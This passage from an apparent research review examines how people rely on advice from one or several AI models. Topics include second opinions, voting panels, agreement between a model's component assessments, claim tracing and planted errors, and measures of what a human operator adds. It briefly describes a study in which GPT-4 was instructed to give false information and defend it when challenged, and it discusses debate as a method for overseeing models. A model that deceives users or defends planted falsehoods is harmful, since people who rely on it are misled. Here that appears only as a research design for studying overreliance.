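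At least half of the participants also can't have read much of the reviews. Reading all 20, at 280 to 300 words each, would take about 24 minutes at 238 words a minute. The median participant finished in 176 seconds, or about 9 seconds a review. These results may apply to people who skim a text and rely on the displayed opinions, rather than to a bookkeeper who has studied a client's file.

In a second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues presented the same workers' judgements as coming from either another crowd worker or a second AI model. The stated source made no significant difference overall. All four groups with second opinions overrode correct advice more often than the control group did. They also followed wrong advice less often, except for the group that saw opinions labelled as AI that usually agreed with the first model. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four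 groups.

This experiment tested the effect of the label, since every opinion really came from a person. A real second AI model would probably share more of the first model's errors, so it would disagree less often when a warning is needed.

A third experiment, with 336 people, gave second opinions only to participants who clicked a button to request one. Across all participants, overreliance still fell and underreliance still rose. Lu and colleagues then compared people who had requested at least one opinion with similar people in the control group. In this comparison, overreliance could fall without a rise in underreliance, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. Because participants chose whether to ask, the difference may come from the kind of person who asks.

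### Panels of one, three and five advisers

A disagreement between one adviser and one other opinion is always a tie. Tsuchiya and Baba gave people larger panels, in which a majority can outvote a dissenter. The advisers were decision trees, each right 70 per cent of the time, so adding advisers did not raise their average accuracy. The comparison of panel sizes uses data from 260 of the 348 participants, in nine groups of 26 to 32.

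Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64 per cent of the time on average. On the income task, their final accuracy was 70.6 per cent with one adviser and 73.7 per cent with three. On the dating task, median accuracy was 64 per cent with one adviser and 68 per cent with three. Both differences were statistically significant, but panel size had no significant effect on predictions of reoffending. Participants were not significantly more accurate with five advisers than with one on any task.

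The evidence is thin for Tsuchiya and Baba's suggestion that there is an optimal panel size. Five advisers did not significantly outperform one, but this doesn't show that five are worse than three, and on the dating task the gain from five came close to significance (p = 0.064). Groups of about 30 people are also small for detecting differences of three or four percentage points.

How much people can gain also depends on the panel. If the trees had made independent errors, a majority vote would have been right 78 per cent of the time with three trees and 84 per cent with five. The real figures were probably lower, because the trees came from one forest trained on the same 500 cases. A researcher should check how much the majority vote gained from the fourth and fifth advisers before blaming people for gaining nothing from them.

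The split within the panel had a much larger effect than its size. This table gives the share of initial disagreements with the majority in which participants switched to its answer:

| Panel | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Three, unanimous | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three, one dissents | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five, unanimous | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five, one dissents | 74% | 38% | 42% |
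| Five, two dissent | 30% | 21% | 28% |

In a panel of three, one dissenter cut switching roughly in half. In a panel of five, one dissenter reduced it significantly on two of the three tasks. On the income task, where participants rated their confidence from 0 to 6, a unanimous panel of three raised mean confidence from 3.90 to 4.41, while a divided panel lowered it from 3.47 to 3.26.

When a panel of five split three to two, its advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba think the near-even split confused people, but such a majority also carries little information. If the advisers are independent and each is right 70 per cent of the time, each yes vote cancels a no vote, so a three-to-two majority is only as reliable as a single adviser. A four-to-one majority would be right 93 per cent of the time and a unanimous five 99 per cent.

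This can't be the whole explanation, because a two-to-one majority is also equivalent to one adviser, and participants with panels of three did become more accurate after seeing that split. Confusion may have contributed, or there may have been too few three-to-two splits to show a gain.

Tsuchiya and Baba also conclude that people were partly counting votes and partly giving in to social pressure. Some participants wrote that they felt pressed to go along with a majority. The ratings are weaker evidence for this conclusion. In the panel-size groups, average ratings of pressure were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. They also correlated switching with perceived pressure and with the perceived intelligence of the AI in each of the nine groups. Three of these 18 correlations were significant, when about one would be expected by chance.

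Another 88 participants received advice from panels of three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational tone. Accuracy and switching were about the same as with the plain advisers, whereas the humanlike advisers should have had more influence if social pressure were strong.

### How much of the following was justified

Unanimous panels were right more often than divided ones, so participants had good reason to follow them more. An operator who follows unanimous advice and questions divided advice is using a cue that predicts accuracy, even if she understands nothing about the case.

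Within each kind of panel, however, participants showed almost no discrimination. Tsuchiya and Baba report RAIR and RSR (the rates at which people switch to right advice and keep their own right answers) separately for unanimous and divided panels. Subtracting RSR from 1 gives the rate of switching to wrong advice. For panels of three, people switched this often:

| Task | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Divided, majority right | Divided, majority wrong |
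|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

The dissenter protected people from wrong majorities, but it also kept them from following right ones. (The figures for unanimous and wrong panels are rough, because each participant saw few such cases.)

Overall accuracy can also overstate how much a unanimous panel should sway an operator. Many of the panel's correct answers are on easy cases, where the operator would have given the same answer anyway. She only has to decide whether to switch when her first answer differs from the panel's, and the panel may be much less accurate in those cases.

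The income results suggest that this happened. When their first answer contradicted a unanimous panel of three, participants switched 84 per cent of the time and ended up right 57 per cent of the time. The panel's accuracy in these cases was therefore between 41 per cent (if it was wrong every time participants kept their answer) and 73 per cent (if it was right every time they did). For unanimous panels of five, the range is 44 to 68 per cent. Switching is a good policy if the panel's accuracy is near the top of these ranges and a bad one if it is near the bottom.

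Unanimous panels of three did not significantly improve accuracy on the income task. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to the participants' high accuracy before the advice. Another possible reason is that when the panel and a participant disagreed, the panel was right only about half the time.

### Agreement that predicts nothing

To find out whether people follow agreement for its own sake, a researcher has to make agreement uninformative. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* does this in an experiment where 240 participants judged whether the asking price in a used-car listing was reasonable or too high. The participants lived in Germany or Austria and had experience buying or evaluating used cars.

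The researchers asked GPT-5.1 about each listing three times, once with only the photographs, once with only the specifications, and once with both. All participants saw the answer based on both, which was the overall verdict. Half of them also saw the other two answers, labelled as photograph-based and specification-based assessments. Only some participants in each half received explanations.

Three automotive experts decided which prices were reasonable. The researchers then selected 64 listings. The two component assessments agreed on 32 of these and disagreed on the other 32, and the overall verdict was right on 24 of each. Whether the components agreed therefore revealed nothing about whether the verdict was right. Each participant judged 16 listings, with these results:

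| | Components hidden | Components shown |
|---|---|---|
| Components agree: followed the right verdict | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Components agree: overrode the wrong verdict | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Components disagree: followed the right verdict | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Components disagree: overrode the wrong verdict | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When people could see that the components agreed, they followed the verdict more often, whether it was right or wrong. When they could see a disagreement, they behaved as if they had seen only the verdict. The researchers had instead expected that showing the components would help most when the components disagreed.

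Visible agreement still raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, because the verdict was right three times out of four. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points when the verdict was right and fell by 12.5 when it was wrong. With the same changes in behaviour, a verdict that was right 58 per cent of the time would have left accuracy unchanged, and a less reliable one would have lowered it. A firm that tested such a display with a good model could easily conclude that it helps people judge advice, and discover the mistake only when the model was used on harder cases.

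Participants received no feedback, so they couldn't have discovered that agreement didn't predict accuracy. Outside the laboratory it usually does, as it did for the nine language models Kohli tested. Trusting agreement is therefore a reasonable habit to bring to a new system. The experiment shows that people do this without evidence from the system in front of them, but it can't show whether they would stop after seeing a few unanimous mistakes.

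The researchers also didn't record whether participants looked at the component assessments on each listing. Some people may have missed the disagreements rather than dismissed them. An eye tracker or an information board would distinguish the two, which matters because a clearer warning helps only people who missed the disagreements.

Professional appraisers might respond differently, but the experiment excluded them, and the other three studies recruited members of the public online. The experiment's participants were more likely to override wrong verdicts if they considered themselves more familiar with used-car prices. This is a reason to expect a practised bookkeeper to resist wrong verdicts more, but self-rated familiarity is a poor measure of professional experience.

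### Why disagreement mattered in one study and not in another

Visible disagreement clearly reduced how much people followed AI advice in Lu and colleagues' experiments but had no effect in the used-car experiment. Both studies compared people who saw the extra opinions with people who judged the same cases without them, but their displays differed.

Lu and colleagues' participants saw two separate advisers, an AI and a worker, and had to choose between them when they disagreed. The used-car participants saw parts of one system, so if the photograph and specification assessments disagreed, they could assume that the system had noticed the conflict and resolved it in the overall verdict. That verdict actually came from a separate query that included the photographs and specifications but neither of the component assessments.

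The stated verdict also changes the vote count. Every answer was either "reasonable" or "overpriced", so when the two components disagreed, the verdict always matched one of them. A participant who simply counted the three answers saw a two-to-one majority for the verdict, whereas a disagreement in the film-review task was one against one.

Counting votes would explain much of the difference. If people treat all votes as equal and independent, a two-to-one majority gives a net lead of one vote, the same as a single verdict, so showing the components should not change how often they follow the advice. They should follow it more often when three answers match, because the lead is larger, and less often when the votes tie, because there is no lead. Tsuchiya and Baba's figures also fit this pattern. Compared with a single adviser, a unanimous panel of three raised switching by 20 to 30 percentage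 points, while a two-to-one majority lowered it by only 5 to 10.

The vote-counting account fails to explain one result. In the film-review task, people didn't follow the AI more when a second opinion agreed with it, even though that made the count two to nothing. Perhaps the disagreements on other reviews had already damaged their trust in the AI. A researcher could test the account by showing people the same three answers with and without calling one of them the overall verdict. If people only count votes, the label should make no difference.

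Agreement and accuracy are also confounded in most of these studies, because advisers who agree are usually right more often. This makes the panel results hard to interpret. Tsuchiya and Baba's trees agreed and disagreed on different cases, so people may have switched more readily when the trees agreed because the explanations for those cases sounded stronger. Controlling for each case's difficulty in a regression would remove only part of this problem, because a researcher can't measure everything that makes a case look easy.

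The confound matters less for the contrast between the film reviews and the used cars. Participants weren't told the correct answers during either task, so they couldn't have learned how well disagreement predicted errors. They could still have noticed that some cases looked harder. With the components hidden, used-car participants overrode 46.2 per cent of wrong verdicts on listings where the components disagreed and 37.5 per cent where they agreed. If the listings where the components disagreed already looked doubtful, participants had less to learn from seeing the disagreement. But the difference is based on eight listings of each kind and may be due to chance.

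Effort may also have mattered. The used-car participants had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing, while the median film-review participant spent about 9 seconds on each review. Someone who has barely read a review relies mostly on the displayed opinions, so when those conflict, she has almost no evidence to go on.

Disagreement can lower reliance selectively. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a 2025 study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, in which inconsistencies within a single explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. The operator can check this kind of inconsistency. If a model tells the bookkeeper that a firm's turnover is below the limit and then concludes that the firm must register, she can see where the reasoning goes wrong. If two models give her conflicting verdicts without explanations, she learns only that at least one of them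 is wrong.

### Agreement among dependent sources

In the used-car experiment, the same model produced both component assessments. They could therefore agree because the model had learned something false about used-car prices, rather than because the photographs and the specifications both supported the same answer. The researchers suggest that participants may have treated the two assessments as separate confirmation.

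*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), an experiment by Yousif, Aboody and Keil in which people judged human sources. By its account, the experiment showed that people may count sources that depend on one another as separate evidence, even when told to count only independent ones. If the same is true of AI advisers, an on-screen note that two models share training data may not be enough to correct the operator's judgement.

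The size of the mistake depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated. Suppose two models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 75 per cent of the time, and neither favours yes or no. When they agree, they are right 90 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 75 per cent of the time if the second model is a copy of the first. With an error correlation of 0.56, which Hossain and colleagues measured among three leading models, they are right about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement then adds about 5 percentage points of accuracy instead of 15, which is consistent with the low effective number of sources.

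Whether the bookkeeper should override two models that agree depends on how likely their answer is to be correct. If the chance is 90 per cent, as it would be if the models had reached their answers independently, she should override them only if her own evidence favours the opposite answer by more than 9 to 1. If the chance is actually 80 per cent, she needs evidence stronger than only 4 to 1. In that case, if she finds an exemption in the client's file that makes the opposite answer 6 times as likely, she should override the models, but she will follow them if she wrongly believes that they are independent.

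The used-car experiment can't show whether participants made this mistake. They may have believed the assessments were independent, or known they weren't and found the matching answers reassuring anyway. To separate these explanations, a researcher could show everyone the same matching answers, truthfully tell half the participants that both came from one model, and ask each person how likely the verdict is to be right. If those who were told give a lower probability than the others but follow the verdict just as often, they understand the dependence but don't act on it.

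## Measuring the use of written answers from several language models

A language model usually answers in paragraphs, and neither a weight nor a rate of following describes what an operator does with them. Suppose a model correctly tells the bookkeeper that a client doesn't have to register, but gives the wrong deadline for firms that do. If she takes the conclusion from this model and the deadline from another, she has partly followed and partly overridden both models.

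Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that agreement and switch fractions fail for written answers because they assume one answer that is either right or wrong. A person can rely on a whole line of argument, one sentence or a phrase. She may accept a model's argument but reject its recommendation, and it is unclear whether that counts as reliance. In a conversation, the first reply may shape her next question, so no single moment separates her own judgement from the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues propose substitutes such as edit distance, acceptance of separate components and planted errors, but they give no user data on how well these work.

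### Tracing claims into the final text

In claim tracing, a researcher splits each answer into claims, which are small statements that can be true or false on their own, and looks for each one in the operator's text. Suppose the bookkeeper asks two models about a client with sales of 120,000 dollars. The first answers that the limit is 100,000 dollars, that the firm has to register within 30 days, and that registering late costs 500 dollars. The second gives the same limit but adds that exports don't count towards it, that the firm therefore doesn't have to register, and that firms above the limit have 20 days. She writes to the client:

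*The limit is $100,000, but exports don't count towards it. Yours came to $30,000, so you don't have to register this year. If you pass the limit, you will have 30 days to register.*

In the trace, a dash means that the text doesn't mention the point:

| Claim | First model | Second model | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit is $100,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exports don't count | – | Yes | Yes |
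| The firm has to register | Yes | No | No |
| Firms have 30 days to register | Yes | No, 20 | Yes |
| Registering late costs $500 | Yes | – | – |
| The client exported $30,000 | – | – | Yes |

Her paragraph makes five claims. Two match only the second model's answer, one matches only the first's, one matches both, and she probably took the last from the client's file. If the true deadline is 20 days, she has reached the right conclusion but copied an error from the model whose conclusion she rejected. A researcher who scored only the conclusion would record a correct override and miss the error.

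The trace shows which parts of the models' answers match her text, but not why. She may have already known the deadline. She may have left out the penalty because she doubted it, thought it irrelevant or never read it. To find out where the deadline came from, a researcher could change 30 days to 25 in the first model's answer for a random half of operators. If 25 then appears in those operators' texts, they took it from that model.

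The result also depends on who or what matches the claims. Suppose the second model had written that exports don't count if the firm keeps proof of shipment. One coder might treat this as a single claim that the bookkeeper kept, while another might count two claims and record that she dropped a condition the client needs to know. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) faced similar decisions in *One vs. Many*, when they compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers. They distinguished five kinds of difference, from opposite main answers to the same details in different words, and coders resolved disagreements by discussion.

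A language model can match thousands of claims cheaply, but it may miss the same qualifications that the models writing the answers missed. Two people should therefore match a sample of the claims without knowing which model made each one, and the researcher should report how often they agree with each other and with the matching model.

### Edit distance and similarity of meaning

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Researchers can compute it without listing the claims in either text, and they often divide it by the length of the longer text. A low distance between a model's answer and the operator's final text suggests copying. The distance between her first draft and her final text shows how much she changed after seeing the answers.

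This measure detects pasted text well but meaning poorly. Removing "not" from "The firm does not have to register" reverses the advice but gives a distance of only 1/7, or about 0.14. "This client can skip registration" gives the same advice as the original sentence but shares no words with it, so its distance is 1.

Measures of semantic similarity are meant to solve the second problem. Software converts each sentence or paragraph into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists, so a paraphrase can score as similar to the original. But a sentence and its opposite can also score as similar, because they share a topic and most of their words. Neither measure can replace checking whether the operator kept or reversed the main claims.

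A similarity score does not distinguish copying from independent agreement, because two competent people who explain the same tax rule will write similar texts. A researcher can estimate this background similarity from bookkeepers who answer the question without seeing any model's output. Suppose their texts have an average similarity of 0.70 to the first model's answer and 0.72 to the second's. For bookkeepers who saw both answers, the averages are 0.80 and 0.74. The increases over the background are 0.10 and 0.02, which suggests that the first model had more influence, although the raw scores are close.

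### Planted errors and the behaviour that goes with them

A planted error is better evidence of copying, because people are unlikely to invent the same odd mistake. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had 77 people do three kinds of task with GPT-4. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to give false information and to defend it if challenged. Participants ranked 15 items by their value for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each.

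The researchers prepared 11 errors for the summary and 20 for the trip. One error in the model's summary was that sneezing flushes out cells, when the article says it flushes out particulates. Each participant's score was the share of the errors that remained in their final text. For the ranking, Liu and colleagues compared how far participants' rankings made with and without the model were from an expert ranking.

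A browser extension recorded mouse movements, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers cut the logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar windows, and looked for groups whose members had kept unusually many or few errors. They describe five patterns:

- In the trip task, people who kept many errors usually copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept few did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
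- People who kept few errors in the summary or the trip plan often began by reading the task page.
- In the ranking task, people who relied heavily on the model went back to it for each item, while others read its answer and then ranked the items on their own.
- In the summary task, people who kept many errors scrolled quickly to obvious places on the page and moved large blocks of text. Those who kept few made small edits at particular points.
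- Nine people in the ranking task paused, questioned the model and then accepted its answer. One reported that it had convinced him when they discussed their disagreement.

The last pattern is a reason not to count follow-up questions as checks. These people suspected an error, but they put their questions to the model that had made it.

The link between pasting and kept errors is partly built into the measure, because someone who pastes a whole answer also pastes its errors and keeps them unless she finds them. An omitted error also scores the same as a corrected one. If a participant never asked about museums, she may never have seen the false admission price. A short summary also has room for fewer errors than a long one. A better score would divide the number of errors a person kept by the number she had seen on topics her text covers.

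Liu and colleagues also gave each window the participant's score for the whole task, so the analysis can't show that an error entered the text during a particular burst of pasting. They acknowledge that time pressure or low motivation could produce the same behaviour and that they have too little data for a predictive model. In the trip task, they used GPT-4 to detect which errors had survived, so any mistakes it made in matching claims affect the scores.

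When an operator uses several models, a researcher could plant a different error in each model's answer. The errors that remain in her finished work would show which answers she copied from without checking. Planting the same error in two answers would show whether she is less likely to catch an error when two models agree.

### What readers take in from conflicting answers

Operators can go on believing an error because they never took in the sentence that contradicts it. Comprehension questions test whether they took it in. Lee and colleagues gave 252 people one, two or three passages on which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. The researchers told participants that an AI assistant had written the passages, then asked them three questions about the main answer and the supporting details.

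Average comprehension was about the same whether or not the passages conflicted. After adjusting for other factors, including how many passages were right, the researchers found that conflict improved comprehension. In separate analyses, the improvement appeared with two passages but not with three.

The evidence for a benefit is weak. Two passages conflict exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so a regression can separate the effect of conflict from the effect of seeing one right passage only by assuming how much each right passage helps. The score also mixes comprehension with accuracy. On the first question, only the true answer counted as correct, so someone who read a passage about Germany and faithfully reported its answer was marked wrong. Questions like those in a freeze probe, such as which model mentioned exports, would better test what the bookkeeper has read.

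Lee and colleagues also asked participants for an answer before showing them the passages, so we can count how many people switched. When all the passages disagreed with a participant's first answer, 54 of 57 people switched. When three passages were split, 38 of 54 switched to the majority's answer. The rate was 71 per cent when the majority was right and 69 per cent when it was wrong. As in the experiments with yes-or-no panels, seeing a conflict made people less likely to follow the answers they were shown but did not help them recognise the right one.

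In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people one GPT-4 answer to a question, ten answers to the same question, and ten with similar sentences highlighted in matching colours. They found that the type of display had no significant effect on ratings of workload, trust or how human the model seemed. The sample was small, and the researchers suspect that participants may not have engaged with all ten answers closely enough to feel the extra work.

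In interviews, some participants treated agreement among the ten answers as a sign of accuracy, and one said they would not have checked Google if the main answer stayed the same. But if one model's answers repeat its errors as much as they did on Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation questions, ten answers provide only about as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

One question was a puzzle about which of three girls has an elder brother. The correct answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues print begin by naming Keira, the eldest child in her family. A reader who counted the names in the first sentences would confidently choose the wrong girl. One of those eight answers ends by naming Clarissa, so anyone tracing claims would have to decide which name to count as its answer.

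### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An operator who reads closely can catch that kind of contradiction without a second model. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether people do. In their experiment, 308 people each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Its answers were right half the time and came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. This table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta:

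| Theta's response | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, so they helped people tell the two apart. Participants didn't give their own answer before seeing Theta's, so these rates include people who would have given the same answer without it. The researchers also chose questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, which probably explains the high agreement with wrong answers in the first row.

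People clicked on a source link in only 26 per cent of the cases where Theta provided any, and 189 of the 308 never clicked. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful in general. They still gave the wrong answer nearly two thirds of the time, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

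Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included both the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half. People still agreed with wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83 per cent when it was consistent.

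Kim and colleagues didn't vary the contradictions experimentally, so those three questions may simply have been easier. The explanations for right answers were all consistent, so the study can't show whether people would also reject a right answer because of a slip in its explanation, as the bookkeeper might if a model misquoted one figure.

### An interface that merges the answers

Software can do some of the comparing for the operator. In *LLMartini*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 383 people with an average age of 24, and 93 per cent reported using two or more models. The researchers then built an interface that sends a question to up to four models. It shows very different answers side by side. When answers overlap, a language model splits them into pieces and merges those with similar meanings. A colour marks each piece that comes from only one model. The user can switch between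 versions where the models cover the same point differently, and can hide or edit any piece.

In the evaluation, 18 people did 12 tasks with LLMartini and 12 by moving between separate browser tabs or apps and combining the answers by hand.

| | Separate tabs or apps | LLMartini |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 3.4 min | 2.6 min |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 60 | 41 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 50 | 76 |

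All three differences were statistically significant, so the interface made combining answers faster and less tiring. It is unknown whether the combined answers were better, because a task ended when the participant found the result acceptable and nobody checked it for errors. Some participants noticed that merging long answers could lose details, so they went back to the originals.

LLMartini shows merged pieces without a colour, partly to signal that the models agree and the content is reliable. Some participants used this to judge quality and trusted what several models had in common, which is risky when models share errors. If two models give the bookkeeper the same outdated limit, LLMartini would merge the two statements and leave the error unmarked, while a correct limit from a third model could appear in colour.

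Researchers could also use an interface of this kind to trace claims without matching them afterwards, since the software already records which model supplied each piece. They would only need to log what the user hides, switches or edits. But the copy button copies everything still visible, so a piece can reach the final text even if the user never read it. Researchers could measure how often that happens by planting errors.

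### Judging between models that argue opposite answers

Other experiments give a person arguments for both answers and ask her to choose one. Researchers in AI safety study this arrangement because people may one day have to supervise models that know more than they do. In the version called debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers before a judge. Debate works only if true arguments are generally easier to defend than false ones.

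A common comparison is a single model that argues for an assigned answer, where the assigned answer is right half the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger models in this role and were less accurate as a result. In practice, however, operators usually know which answer a model prefers, and that may bias how they read the arguments.

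Recchia and colleagues therefore recruited 192 people and told them that GPT-4 was usually but not always correct. It was right on 75 per cent of the questions, which were too specialised for most participants to answer unaided. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it freely, and the other half went straight to the conversation. Everyone gave probabilities for the possible answers before and after, so the researchers could detect a shift from 90 to 60 per cent that a final yes or no would not show.

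Reading both arguments gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy when the model was wrong. Both results can hold if reading the arguments also lowered accuracy when the model was right. If the model is right three times out of four, for example, a 4-point loss when it is right would cancel a 12-point gain when it is wrong.

In a second experiment, people read long answers from the model and then researched the questions online, some with guidance from the model on what to check. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence after checking would therefore have been a misleading measure of how well they had checked.

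Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right, although harder questions could have led to longer conversations. Participants may have succeeded simply by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the chatbot.

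Unlike the bookkeeper, these judges saw an opposing argument on every question, so its presence was no warning. The same was true for the people who saw a dissenting model on every hotel review. To find out whether operators treat real disagreement as a warning, a researcher has to let each model give its own answer and include the cases where the models agree.

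## What the operator adds to the whole system

A bookkeeper can read every answer, weigh the models sensibly and still give her firm no more correct answers than its best model would have given without her. The replacement test measures what the operator adds by scoring the same cases with the operator and the models together, with the best single model, with a majority or weighted rule, and with the operator alone. Her contribution is the first score minus the score the firm would get without her.

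Suppose three independent models are right 90, 70 and 70 per cent of the time, and the bookkeeper is right 75 per cent of the time alone and 88 per cent with the models.

| Who or what decides | Correct | Bookkeeper with models, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper alone | 75% | +13 points |
| Majority of the three models | 86.8% | +1.2 |
| Strongest model | 90% | −2 |
| Ideal weighting of the models | 90% | −2 |
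| Ideal weighting of the models and her first answers | 91.7% | −3.7 |

The 13 points, which a software seller would probably quote, measure what the models add to the bookkeeper. How much she adds to the models depends on what the firm would do without her. She adds about one point if the firm would otherwise take a majority vote, but subtracts two if it would otherwise use the strongest model.

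The last row assumes that her errors are also independent of the models'. Under that assumption, her first answers could add only 1.7 points to the strongest model's score, even with perfect weighting. To add more, she would have to do something the rule can't, such as look up the exemption that one model cites.

The researcher has to choose the best model, and fit any weighted rule, on earlier cases. Suppose three models are each right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. On a test of 100 questions, the highest of their three scores will average about 83. If the researcher used that score as the baseline, an operator who scored 81 would seem worse than the best model, although she may be slightly better than any of them.

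Researchers also need many cases to detect a small contribution. If the bookkeeper and the strongest model both answer the same questions, and exactly one of them is right on one question in ten, the researcher needs about 1,000 questions to distinguish a difference of two percentage points in accuracy from chance.

### The average of many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper expresses each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

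On the measures the experimenters chose, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). By those measures, the average firm would have done better to use only the better performer.

The result depended heavily on which of the two was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study that used the same experimental design for both:

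| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this, assuming that people's errors were independent of the AI's and that people kept any answer the AI shared. When only the person or only the AI was right about a hotel review, people chose the right answer about 60 per cent of the time, while copying the AI would have been right 69 per cent of the time. In such cases with the birds, they chose the right answer about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent if they had always kept their own answer. Some participants also saw how accurate the AI was on the kind of case in front of them, which may have helped.

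The kind of task also mattered. Combinations lost accuracy when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19), but with only 34 results it could have been due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The bookkeeper does both, since she decides whether a client has to register and then writes the letter.

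Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. The new set of 420 papers hardly overlaps with the old one, but the pattern is the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone, so we can't tell from more than nine in ten of them whether the person was worth including.

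Results were better on both comparisons when the person and the AI did different parts of the work. This is only an idea to test in future experiments, because studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. The agents may also have misread some papers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an agent from another model family check more, but they acknowledge that different model families may make similar errors.

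Both analyses compare a person and an AI system working together with the better of the two working alone. An operator with several models faces a harder test, because she may also have to beat a rule that combines the models' outputs by majority or by weighting.

### More correct answers without more skill

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that a new feature can raise accuracy merely by making people follow the AI more. Suppose the bookkeeper has one model that is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. She follows it on 80 questions that she picks at random, and ends up with 68 correct answers. The firm then tries two new displays:

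| | Before | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers she follows | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Right answers she follows (of 80) | 64 | 72 | 67 |
| Wrong answers she overrides (of 20) | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Her correct answers | 68 | 74 | 74 |

Accuracy rises by six points with either display. With display A, she follows the model more often but still at random, and catches half as many of its errors as before. With display B, she follows it as often as before but is better at choosing which answers to follow, and catches nearly twice as many errors. If display A made her follow every answer, her accuracy would rise to 80 per cent and she would catch no errors.

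A firm that employs the operator to catch the model's errors should want display B, but accuracy alone can't distinguish it from display A. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore recommend separating how much of the AI's advice people follow from how well they choose which advice to follow. The larger gains from explanations in the 2026 meta-analysis are ambiguous in the same way, because people may simply have followed a better AI more often.

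An operator also cannot improve on a good model if she overrides it too often. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time makes 10 errors in 100 yes-or-no answers. If she overrides 20 of those answers, she corrects at most 10 errors and makes at least 10 right answers wrong, so at best she matches the model's accuracy.

### Dividing the loss

To separate the loss from a wrong level of reliance from the loss from poor discrimination, Guo and colleagues use four scores:

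- R₀, the baseline, is the better of always following the AI and always keeping one's own answer.
- R, the benchmark, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the two answers case by case.
- Rₘ is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the operator did.
- B is the operator's own score.

Then

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

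Suppose the bookkeeper and one model initially disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The model is right on 90 per cent of the 70 routine questions and 20 per cent of the 30 that involve exports. She follows it on 50 routine questions and 10 export questions, chosen at random within each kind.

| Policy | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always follow the model (R₀) | 69 |
| Follow it on all routine questions and never on exports (R) | 87 |
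| Follow it on 60 routine questions and nowhere else (Rₘ) | 79 |
| What she did (B) | 65 |

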